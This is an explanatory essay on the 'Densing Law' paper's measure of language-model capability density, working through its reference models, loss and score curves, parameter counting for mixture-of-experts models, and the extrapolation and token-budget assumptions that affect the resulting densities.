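# How the Densing Law paper defines and measures the capability density of language models

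## What capability density means

Capability density measures how much benchmark performance a large language model delivers per parameter. Xiao, Cai and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest introduced it in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) because they wanted a single number for grading models of very different sizes. They found that the highest density among open models was doubling roughly every three months, and they named this trend the "Densing Law". A revised version of the paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025.

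"Capacity density" and "capability density" refer to the same ratio. The preprint uses "capacity density" in its definition and "capability density" in its closing sections. Tsinghua University's news item on the journal version, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, uses only "capability density".

### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Meta trained Llama-1, released in February 2023, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama-3 on 15 trillion.

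In pre-training, the long first phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Xiao and colleagues measure only base models, partly because instruction data may resemble the test questions and partly because the later phases introduce differences (the quality of human annotations, the choice of algorithm) that have little to do with the base model.

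A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. The preprint uses five: MMLU for knowledge, BBH for logical reasoning, MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP for programming.

Loss is a more basic quantity than a benchmark score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, usually averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3, so a lower loss means better prediction.

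Loss falls with model size in a remarkably regular way. In its simplest form, the scaling law for a model with $N$ parameters and plenty of training data is

$$L = A \cdot N^{-\alpha}$$

where $A$ sets the height of the curve and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted a curve of this kind and got an exponent of about 0.076, which means that doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Such laws summarise what researchers have observed so far, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that they are not mathematical guarantees and may break down beyond the scales anyone has tried.

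The law can also be used in reverse, to convert a cut in loss into an equivalent increase in model size. If doubling a model's size cuts its loss by 5%, then a model that achieves the same cut another way, such as through cleaner data, performs as well as a model twice its size. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, even a 1% cut is equivalent to about 14% more parameters. Density relies on this kind of conversion, and because the curve is so flat, small differences in loss become large differences in equivalent size.

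### From a score to a density

Xiao and colleagues describe two trends that seem to conflict. Developers had built ever larger models to get better results (GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, PaLM with 540 billion), but they were also shrinking models to make them cheap to run or small enough for a phone. Ranking models by benchmark score reflects only the first effort. The researchers asked whether they could grade the quality of models at different scales. Tsinghua University says the idea was inspired by Moore's Law, which describes the steady rise in the density of transistors on a chip.

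The measurement needs a yardstick. The authors trained a family of small models with one recipe, the reference models, and from them derived a function $f$ that gives the benchmark score a reference model would reach at any size: $S = f(N)$. (They build $f$ out of two fitted curves, one from size to loss and one from loss to score, and suppose that the reference model has seen one trillion tokens.) Now take a target model, the one to be graded, with $N$ parameters and a score of $S$. Running the function in reverse gives its effective parameter size, the smallest number of parameters with which a reference model would match that score:

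$$\hat{N} = f^{-1}(S)$$

Density is the effective size divided by the actual size:

$$\rho = \frac{f^{-1}(S)}{N}$$

If a 2B model gets a score that the reference family would only reach at 6B, its density is 3. If the reference family would reach that score at 1B, the density is 0.5. The reference models have density 1 by definition.

Capability density converts the benchmark score into a number of parameters before dividing by the model's actual size. Dividing the score directly by the number of parameters would be misleading, because benchmark points do not behave like a physical quantity. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a five-million-parameter model that only guesses would score 25%, or 5,000 points per billion parameters, while a 70B model with a perfect score would get 1.4. The conversion avoids this problem by giving the numerator and denominator the same unit.

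Density is always relative to the reference family. Xiao and colleagues write that current technology cannot accurately assess a language model's absolute capability level, so they measure relative density instead. A density of 3 means that a model has three times the effective size per parameter of the reference recipe on the benchmarks used. If the researchers had chosen a stronger reference recipe, the same target models would have had lower densities.

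### Which comparisons need the curve

Some comparisons between models do not depend on the yardstick at all. Write the ratio of two densities as

$$\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2} = \frac{f^{-1}(S_1)}{f^{-1}(S_2)} \cdot \frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

If the two models have the same score, the first fraction is 1 for any reference curve $f$ that rises with size, so the comparison depends only on their sizes. A model with the same score as another but half as many parameters is therefore twice as dense.

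The preprint's own example is of this kind. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released on 1 February 2024, performs about as well as Mistral-7B, released four months earlier by the French company Mistral, with 35% of the parameters. That makes it about 2.9 times as dense. MiniCPM is a product of the same two institutions that proposed the measure, and the claim of a match holds only on average. These are the scores that Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, report for the five benchmarks:

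| Benchmark | MiniCPM-2.4B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.46 | 62.69 |
| BBH | 36.87 | 41.06 |
| MATH | 10.24 | 5.00 |
| HumanEval | 50.00 | 27.44 |
| MBPP | 47.31 | 45.20 |
| Average | 39.6 | 36.3 |

The smaller model scores much higher on HumanEval, so its density there is more than 2.9 times Mistral's, and again no curve is needed to show this. On MMLU, the smaller model scores nine points lower, so its density must be less than 2.9 times Mistral's. How much less depends on how much larger a reference model must be to score 63 instead of 53, and the smaller model might have no density advantage at all.

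Two details make the comparison even less exact. Hu and colleagues leave 0.3 billion embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors) out of MiniCPM's 2.4B. Counting those parameters, a nominal 7B model is only about 2.6 times as large. The researchers also treat a stage of fine-tuning on instruction data as part of the base model's training, so MiniCPM is not strictly a base model.

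If the simple scaling law holds for the reference family and the two target models have losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, then the ratio of their effective sizes is $(L_2/L_1)^{1/\alpha}$. The coefficient $A$ cancels because changing it scales every density by the same factor. For any two unequal losses, the exponent $\alpha$ determines how far apart the effective sizes are.

### Does one recipe have one density?

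The measure rests on what Tsinghua University calls a core hypothesis, that fully trained models of different sizes made by the same process should have the same density. This hypothesis matters for comparing models across scales, which is the measure's purpose, though not for computing the ratio for a single model. If density varies with size within the same process, a density gap between a 2B model and a 70B model partly reflects their difference in size as well as the processes used to make them.

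The algebra shows when the hypothesis holds. Let the recipe follow $L = A N^{-\alpha}$ and the reference family $L = A_0 N^{-\alpha_0}$. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the reference size gives

$$\rho = \left(\frac{A_0}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha_0} N^{\,\alpha/\alpha_0 - 1}$$

The size $N$ cancels only if $\alpha = \alpha_0$, so the recipe has the same density at every size if and only if its exponent equals that of the reference.

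For example, if the recipe has an exponent of 0.30, the reference has an exponent of 0.25 (both invented), and the two curves meet at 1B parameters, then the density is $N^{0.2}$, with $N$ in billions. The density is 0.87 at 0.5B, 1 at 1B, 1.5 at 8B and 2.3 at 70B. These models are all fully trained with the same recipe, but someone who looked only at the densities would conclude that the makers of the 70B model had the better method.

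This is hard to reconcile with a remark in the preprint's discussion of how its law relates to the scaling law. Xiao and colleagues write that developers can increase $\alpha$ through better data, algorithms and architecture. If developers do that while the reference stays fixed, the equal-density hypothesis fails for the improved recipes. For the hypothesis to hold, progress would have to come through $A$ instead. For instance, with an exponent of 0.25 for both the recipe and the reference, a recipe that cuts $A$ by 16% doubles its density at every size.

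Which of the two happens in practice? Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, come down firmly on the side of the coefficient. They argue that generic features of current language models fix the exponents (one third for model size, if the network's width and depth are in the right proportion), and that changes in data and architecture shift only the coefficients. If they are right, the equal-density hypothesis is sound and the preprint's remark about raising $\alpha$ is mistaken. Their formula fits published losses from two independent model families well. It remains a hypothesis by their own description, though, and a good fit with fixed exponents does not show that slightly different exponents would fit worse. (Their one third is not comparable with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, because they first subtract a floor below which the loss cannot fall.)

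Experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give similar evidence about architecture. They trained small networks of up to 29 million parameters and compared a modern Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with a version that had four components reverted to early designs. The two had nearly identical exponents, while an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, had a clearly different one. These exponents describe how loss falls with training compute rather than with parameters, so the evidence is indirect. More importantly, the team did not vary the training data, and Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise in density to the amount and quality of data. Equal density therefore looks like a fair approximation among Transformers trained on similar data. The most important question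 here is whether better data changes the exponent, and Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers generally expect data to play an important role in determining it.

The hypothesis is also limited to "fully trained" models. Xiao and colleagues explain that limits on computing power and data usually keep developers from fully optimising the training of extremely large models. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a low density in a very large model can always be attributed to incomplete training.

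The measured gain in density between two models depends on the reference's exponent, even when the models are the same size. In another hypothetical example, a newer model is eight times as dense as an older one of the same size, measured against a reference with exponent 0.25. Its loss must then be lower by a factor of $8^{0.25}$, or about 1.68. Against a reference with exponent 0.30, the same difference in loss gives a density gain of $8^{0.25/0.30}$, or about 5.7, which is nearly a third smaller even though neither model has changed.

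Gundlach and colleagues found a more extreme case of the same effect in a related measure, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed for a given performance. They considered a series of improved Transformers, all of one type, each trained with more compute than the last. The factor grows about 63% a year, by their extrapolation, when the series is compared with LSTMs, but it stays constant at two when the comparison is with ordinary Transformers. The same mechanism applies to density, although density compares parameters rather than compute, and using a Transformer as the reference model should rule out anything so extreme among Transformer models.

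### What to count in a mixture-of-experts model

The denominator is harder to determine for a mixture-of-experts model because its parameters can be counted in two ways. Many of the model's layers contain a large number of parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a routing mechanism sends each token through only a few of them. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) distinguishes total parameters, which include every expert, from active parameters, which include only the shared parts of the network and the experts chosen for a given token.

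The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In most layers, each token uses eight of 256 experts, plus one expert that every token uses. The effective size depends only on the score, so the model's density is about 18 times higher when calculated with active parameters instead of total parameters.

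The choice between counting active and total parameters also changes which model looks efficient. The report compares the DeepSeek-V3 base model with two conventional, or dense, models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. DeepSeek-V3 scores higher than both on all five benchmarks that the density measure uses. It also has the fewest active parameters of the three, so by that count it must be at least 1.9 times as dense as Qwen2.5 and at least about 11 times as dense as Llama-3.1, whatever the reference curve looks like. But it has the most total parameters. By that count, it would need an effective size more than nine times that of Qwen2.5 to be equally dense, and we can't tell whether it has one without the reference curve.

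Xiao and colleagues do not say whether to count a mixture-of-experts model's total or active parameters. Their definition refers only to the model's parameters, and they mention mixture-of-experts models only in the title of a work they cite. The omission is a little surprising, since seven of them also co-wrote the paper by Hu and colleagues, which describes MiniCPM-MoE, a model with 13.6 billion total parameters and 4 billion active ones. That paper puts it on a par with the 34B version of Llama 2. If the two do perform equally, MiniCPM-MoE is 2.5 times as dense as the Llama model by total parameters, or 8.5 times by active parameters.

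There are reasons to use either the active or the total parameter count. The computation for each token depends on the active count, and making inference (running a finished model) cheaper was a large part of the authors' motive. But a device has to store all the experts, so the total matters to anyone trying to fit a model onto a phone.

Whether to count total or active parameters may also depend on the benchmark. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on obscure facts and found that, among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explained 41%. This supports using the total count for tests of knowledge, though Li's questions are far more obscure than those in MMLU, and the result provides little evidence about mathematics or programming.

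Xiao and colleagues suggest that future work replace parameters with inference FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a model performs to produce its answer. Density would then be the ratio of effective to actual operations. They propose this because newer models reason at length before answering. The change would also settle whether to count all parameters or only active ones, largely in favour of active ones, but the measure would not include the memory needed to store the rest.

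## From parameter count to loss: the reference models

The first of the two curves behind the yardstick function $f$ predicts loss. Xiao and colleagues trained small models of several sizes on several amounts of text and fitted the formula

$$\mathcal{L} = aN^{-\alpha} + bD^{-\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that comes from the model being too small. Each doubling of $N$ multiplies it by $2^{-\alpha}$. The second term is the loss that comes from too little training, and it shrinks in the same way as $D$ grows. Because the terms add, a huge model trained on very little text still has the whole of the second term, and a tiny model with endless text still has the whole of the first.

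### Six small models

The reference family has six sizes. Each model trained on 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives these ranges:

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Shortest run (tokens) | Longest run (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2M | 8 | 256 | 52M | 315M |
| 31.5M | 12 | 512 | 315M | 1.9B |
| 106M | 18 | 768 | 1.1B | 6.4B |
| 245M | 24 | 1,024 | 2.5B | 14.7B |
| 477M | 30 | 1,280 | 4.8B | 28.6B |
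| 828M | 36 | 1,536 | 8.3B | 49.7B |

All six reference models are Transformers with gated feed-forward layers and grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values to save memory. They were trained on the training corpus of MiniCPM-3-4B, a model meant for phones and similar devices and a later, larger relative of MiniCPM-1-2.4B.

The training lengths range from below to above about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found to make the best use of a fixed training budget. The same researchers showed that the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) can distort a scaling law. If the rate is scheduled to decline over a period more than 25% longer than the actual run, the model ends up noticeably worse than it should. Xiao and colleagues used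 a Warmup-Stable-Decay schedule, in which the rate rises, stays level and then falls, so that runs of different lengths can all finish with a proper decline.

### Why the loss covers only the answers

Scaling laws usually predict the average loss over a body of general text. A benchmark item consists of a question, which the model only has to read, and an answer, which it has to produce. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the conditional loss, which covers only the answer:

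$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{instruction})$$

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02.

For multiple-choice questions, the loss could be computed on either the text of the correct choice or its letter. Using the text ignores the wrong choices, but Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that a multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to a few specific wrong answers. Using the letter bases the loss on a single token, which Xiao and colleagues consider unstable.

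The 2025 paper *Capability Salience Vector* supports their decision to use neither general text nor the answer alone. Curves fitted to the loss on the correct answers alone missed models' MMLU scores by about 18 percentage points and their BBH scores by about 29. Curves fitted to the loss on general text were only a little better, with errors of about 15 and 24 points.

For multiple-choice problems, Xiao and colleagues put the question and all its options in the input, and treat a written analysis followed by the correct letter as the answer. For mathematics and other complex problems, the answer is a series of reasoning steps and the final result. Most benchmarks don't supply these steps, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write them for every test question.

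Written reasoning also makes very small models informative. Most of the reference models do no better on the benchmarks than random guessing, so their scores are almost useless for measuring the effect of size. But a model that can't solve a problem may still assign fairly high probability to each step of a solution, given the earlier steps. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used this to compare 25 training corpora. They ran models of 4 to 90 million parameters over solutions written by a larger model, and checked how often the solution's next token was among the small model's top five guesses. This measure identified the better of two corpora more than 85% of the time, even with small models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the billion-parameter models whose performance it was meant to predict.

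### Agreement with GPT-4o's wording

The first curve tracks how much probability the reference models assign to the particular sentences GPT-4o wrote. Because a correct solution can take many forms, a reference model that assigns more probability to a different valid solution has a higher loss, even if it would have scored just as well. *Entropy Regularization* describes the same mismatch in training. Its 2026 experiments show a model one of many possible solutions, then accept any correct final answer or any program that passes the tests.

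This would be a serious problem if density compared models from different developers by their loss on GPT-4o's text. Patel and colleagues tested 18 models from six families on hard reasoning benchmarks. One of their baselines came from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025). It measures loss on a frontier model's reasoning and gives more weight to tokens that the frontier model was confident about. That weighting should reduce the effect of arbitrary wording, but the rank correlation with the models' actual scores was only 0.33, where 1 is a perfect match. A learned combination of other statistics, such as how uncertain the model was at each token, reached 0.81.

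However, the density calculation converts a target model's benchmark score into a loss rather than measuring the model's loss on GPT-4o's text, so it doesn't directly penalize the model for writing differently from GPT-4o. The reference models also share one recipe, which should keep their differences in style small.

GPT-4o's wording can still affect the shape of the curve. A model reduces its loss both by learning GPT-4o's phrasing and by learning to solve the problems, and these two abilities may not improve at the same rate as models grow. If small models learn the style easily but not the reasoning, the exponent $\alpha$ reflects a mixture of the two. Solutions by another writer could then give a different $\alpha$, and therefore different densities.

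### The missing constant

Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted a similar formula to more than 400 training runs, with models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, but theirs has a third term:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$ is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because text is never fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) estimated it at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of their data, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated $E$ at 1.82. With the refitted formula, an 8B model trained on one trillion tokens has a loss of about 2.08, and $E$ makes up nearly nine tenths of it.

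Xiao and colleagues leave out the constant, which sets a floor on the loss. Without it, their formula implies that a large enough model with enough training would predict every word of GPT-4o's solutions with certainty. That can't be right, since there is usually more than one way to continue a sentence. The floor is probably lower than for general text, because the question narrows down what can follow.

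Leaving out the constant usually makes the fitted curve too shallow. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, fitted the losses of six models from the Pythia family with and without it. Without it, the exponent was about half as large and the squared error was almost ten times greater. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, predicted the second half of five language models' learning curves from the first half, and the errors were roughly 9 to 25 times as large without the constant. Leaving out the constant made little difference when they predicted scores on a set of language tasks, but the first curve in the density measure predicts loss.

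This probably makes the densities too low. On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line, but a power law with a floor gradually levels off. A straight line fitted to small models therefore runs below the true curve at large sizes. This makes large reference models appear better than they would really be, so a smaller one seems enough to match the target.

Suppose the reference family's true curve at some fixed number of tokens were $0.2 + 0.4N^{-0.35}$, with $N$ in billions. A pure power law drawn through the smallest and largest reference sizes would have an exponent of 0.29. A target model that matched a 27B reference model would have a loss of 0.326, but the pure power law would assign that loss to a model of about 8B, so the target's calculated density would be less than a third of what it should be.

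The actual error may well be smaller, because the data term can partly replace the constant. If the fitted $\beta$ is close to zero, $bD^{-\beta}$ hardly changes with $D$ and acts as a floor on the loss. The formula would then underestimate the benefit of more training data.

Adding the constant wouldn't necessarily fix the extrapolation either, because its value is hard to estimate from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), laws fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters agreed well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely from one sample of runs to another. *Skaling* (2026) attributes much of the extrapolation error in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to the same weakness. Fitting differences between runs, so that $E$ cancels out, reduced the error on distant predictions from 2.46% to 0.79% on one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% on another.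 With only six small models, Xiao and colleagues had to choose between a formula that is probably biased and one whose constant they could barely estimate.

### How far the curve has to stretch

Training a model takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations. The largest reference run, with 828 million parameters and about 50 billion tokens, took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$. Xiao and colleagues assign Google's Gemma-2-9B a density of about 3, which implies an effective size of 27B. Effective size assumes a reference model trained on one trillion tokens, so a 27B reference model would take about $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. That is about 650 times the compute of the largest reference run, with 33 times as many parameters and 20 times as many tokens.

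Even low densities depend on extrapolation, because one trillion tokens is 20 times as many as the longest reference run used. At an effective size of 1B parameters, it is also 1,000 tokens per parameter, while no reference model was trained on more than 60 tokens per parameter.

Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that projections from very small models differ from those from larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula, which includes a constant term, becomes less accurate as the compute gap between the fitted and predicted models widens.

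In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) illustrate how large the uncertainty can be. They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to four published sets of training runs, then searched for other constants that fitted the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. The comparison assumed 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the estimates of model size differed by a factor of roughly 4 to 12. Some of this comes from imperfect fitting, but on synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still gave compute estimates that differed 75-fold.

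Xiao and colleagues' formula has one constant fewer, which should reduce the scatter, but they extrapolate about twice as far in compute. The effective size of a model like Gemma-2-9B could therefore quite possibly be wrong by a factor of several. If the error were the same factor for every model, comparisons between densities would still hold. But extrapolation errors tend to grow with distance, so they probably affect the models with the largest effective sizes most. The researchers did check predictions for larger models, but that check covered the second curve, from loss to score.

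### A fixed budget of one trillion tokens

The loss formula has two inputs, so a given loss corresponds to many combinations of size and training length. To get a single effective size, Xiao and colleagues fix the reference token budget, $D_0$, at one trillion tokens. They then subtract the data term from the target's loss $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ and solve for size:

$$\hat{N} = \left(\frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}} - bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha}$$

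A reference model thus has a density of 1 only if it was trained on one trillion tokens. The researchers trained their six on far fewer, so each has a density below 1 when measured against their own curve.

A model trained for longer than the budget gets a higher density even if nothing else about it is better. To see this, take an invented law for the reference recipe:

$$L = 0.6\,N^{-0.25} + 0.1\,D^{-0.25}$$

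with $N$ in billions and $D$ in trillions. An 8B model trained on one trillion tokens has a loss of 0.457 and a density of 1. If the same model trains on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama-3 did, its data term falls from 0.1 to 0.051 and its loss to 0.408. A reference model limited to one trillion tokens would need 14.5B parameters to match that. The 8B model now has a density of 1.8, with the same architecture, the same kind of data and no better method.

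Larger models gain more density from the same extra training. Under this law, training on 15 trillion tokens gives a 1B model a density of 1.4 and a 70B model a density of 3.0, because the reduction in the data term is a larger share of the larger model's remaining loss. The hypothesis that a recipe has the same density at every model size therefore fails here, even for the reference recipe.

The effect could be larger in practice. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted to real training runs, the 8B model would have a density of 2.9. (Those constants describe loss on general text, and 15 trillion tokens is well beyond the data behind them.)

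Xiao and colleagues give MiniCPM-3-4B a density of about 3, although they trained the reference models on its training corpus. Better data therefore probably can't explain much of the difference between it and the reference models. The remaining explanations are longer training, a better architecture or training method, and errors in the extrapolated curve.

This isn't necessarily a flaw by the standards of the Densing Law paper, which counts more data as a source of density and favors models that are cheap to run. Developers often share that aim. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they deliberately train small models far beyond 20 tokens per parameter to reduce inference costs. In the invented example, the 8B model takes about eight times as much compute to train as the 14.5B reference model, but only 55% as much to run. At two operations per parameter for each token, the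 compute saved in use exceeds the extra training compute after about 49 trillion tokens. That is a lot of use for a research model, but a very popular model could reach it.

Training on more tokens doesn't have to take more compute if the model is smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a 70B model, with the same compute as the older 280B Gopher but on more than four times as many tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of benchmarks, so its density on those benchmarks is more than four times Gopher's, whichever reference curve is used. Apart from a few small changes, such as a different optimiser, the gain came from splitting the same compute differently between model size and data.

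Still, Xiao and colleagues also present density as a measure of "training quality", and they warn developers that simply enlarging the training corpus raises costs and slows development. Under their measure, though, enlarging the corpus raises a model's density. They could isolate the quality of the training recipe by replacing $D_0$ in the formula with the number of tokens the target model was trained on. The 8B model in the example would then have a density of 1, however long it trained.

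## From benchmark score back to effective parameters

Xiao and colleagues need a second curve to convert a benchmark score to a loss. They can't fit it using the reference models alone, because those models' scores are mostly at chance level and show no trend.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) show how long such a flat stretch can last. They tested Delphi, a family of models trained with increasing amounts of compute, on GSM8K's school-level word problems. Accuracy stayed at the noise floor until training reached about $10^{22}$ operations, about 40 times the compute of the largest reference run used for the density measure. The team then gave the models graded amounts of help, such as part of a worked solution, so that even small ones scored above zero. Extrapolating from those scores to predict accuracy without help cut the median forecasting error from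 21 to 4.3 percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues took a different route and brought in stronger models.

### A sigmoid from loss to score

Their score curve is a sigmoid, which is S-shaped and flat at both ends:

$$S = \frac{c}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\mathcal{L} - l)}} + d$$

They chose this shape because a model with a very high loss should score about as well as random guessing, and a model with a very low loss should approach the best possible score. The formula has four constants to fit:

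- $d$ is the floor, the score of a model that only guesses. It should be about 0.25 on a multiple-choice test with four options and close to 0 on a programming test.
- $c$ is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, so the ceiling is $c + d$. This can be below 1 if some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.
- $l$ is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.
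- $\gamma$ sets how steeply the score changes around that midpoint.

The constant $\gamma$ has to be negative, although the preprint doesn't state its sign. If it were positive, models that predict the answers worse would get higher scores. With a negative $\gamma$, the exponential grows as the loss rises, which lowers the score towards $d$.

### Which models the curve rests on

The two-step approach comes from Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta first related training compute to the probability that small models assigned to correct answers. It then fitted a sigmoid from that probability to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models, which were stronger than the small ones, to cover the upper part of the curve. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast for the 405B flagship was only slightly too low, even though its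 training used about 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small models. This is an impressive result, but it covers only one benchmark and one model.

Xiao and colleagues used MiniCPM-3 models in place of Llama 2, along with checkpoints from partway through their training. These models range from 0.5 billion to tens of billions of parameters. They have the same vocabulary as the reference models, so both sets split the answers into the same tokens, but their sizes and training data differ.

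To check the curve, the researchers fitted it to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions. They report that the predictions were effective but give no error figure. Two models from the same family are weak evidence. The researchers also used the larger models' measured losses as inputs, so the check doesn't test the loss curve or the two curves combined.

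The curve from size to loss comes from the reference models, and the curve from loss to score comes from MiniCPM-3. Joining them therefore also requires assuming that a reference model and a MiniCPM-3 model with equal losses would get equal scores.

### How reliably loss predicts scores

Critics have questioned both the choice of a sigmoid and the assumption that average loss is enough to predict every score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that laws of this type make that assumption, and argues that they are too rigid to follow the patterns real tasks produce.

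Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. That figure is probably too low for the density measure. They looked for a nearly straight line after a simple transformation, so they counted a task with a sudden, sigmoid-like jump as irregular. They also used loss on general text or code, which is less directly related to the benchmark score than loss on the benchmark's own answers.

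More worryingly, they found that which of two training corpora gave better scores at a given loss on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, depended on the text used to measure that loss. Models with equal losses can therefore have different scores if they learned from different data. MMLU scores rose as loss fell in both studies that Lourie and colleagues compared, but the shape and noisiness of the trend differed greatly between them.

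*Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that, for models trained on different data mixtures, accurately predicting benchmark scores from loss takes more than 200 validation sets. Predictions based on conditional loss on the right answers should require far fewer, though using one number per benchmark is still a major simplification.

The closest test of the density method comes from Apple. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and tried a two-step law with the same four-constant sigmoid. The law fitted the existing runs well, but its predictions for runs with more compute were off by 4.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.5 for a law that predicts the score directly from compute. The researchers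 attribute the larger error to compounding, with the sigmoid amplifying small errors in the predicted loss.

Xiao and colleagues couldn't realistically use a direct law, because fitting one requires models that score above chance. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored within five points of random guessing, and their fit included runs with 24 times the compute of the largest reference run.

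### The five benchmarks

A base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, so evaluators usually put a few solved examples before the question to show it what to do. "5-shot" means five such examples. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model also writes out its reasoning before it answers. Xiao and colleagues used these settings:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Solved examples | Chain of thought |
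|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge across academic and professional subjects | 5 | No |
| BBH | Difficult logical reasoning | 3 | Yes |
| MATH | Mathematical problem solving | 4 | Yes |
| HumanEval | Writing a function from its description | 0 | No |
| MBPP | Writing short Python programs | 3 | Yes |

These settings are still common. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses the same numbers of examples for the four benchmarks it includes (all but MBPP), and *TuringLLM* (2026) uses the same numbers for MMLU, BBH and MATH.

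On MMLU, the loss is computed over a written analysis followed by the answer letter, but without chain-of-thought prompting, the score is based on the letter alone. A model could be good at following an analysis but still be poor at picking the letter without one.

The target models' scores may not all come from the same set-up either, since Xiao and colleagues preferred to take them from each developer's own technical report. Prompts can shift a score a little. *DeepSeek-V4* lists a score of 83.1 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro base model on the exam questions of AGIEval with no examples in the prompt, and the company's later report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 84.4 for the same model with three to five examples.

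### Running both curves in reverse

To get from a score to a density, start by solving the sigmoid for the loss. Subtract $d$ from both sides, isolate the exponential and take logarithms:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = l - \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{c}{S - d} - 1\right)$$

This is the loss at which the score curve reaches the target's score. The loss curve then turns it into an effective size.

Suppose the reference family follows the invented law from the previous section, which is $0.6N^{-0.25} + 0.1$ at one trillion tokens, with $N$ in billions. Suppose also that the score curve has the invented parameters $c = 0.7$, $d = 0.25$, $l = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -10$, and that an 8B target model scores 0.75.

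1. The score is 0.5 above the floor, and $0.7/0.5 - 1 = 0.4$.
2. The logarithm of 0.4 is −0.916, so the loss is $0.5 - 0.0916 = 0.408$.
3. Subtracting the data term of 0.1 leaves 0.308, the part of the loss that depends on size.
4. Dividing by 0.6 gives 0.514, and raising that to the power −4 gives an effective size of 14.3B.
5. Dividing by 8B gives a density of 1.8.

The same steps give very different results for other scores:

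| Score of the 8B model | Implied loss | Effective size | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.441 | 9.6B | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.408 | 14.3B | 1.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.370 | 24.4B | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.244 | 306B | 38 |
| 0.94 | 0.077 | No solution | No solution |

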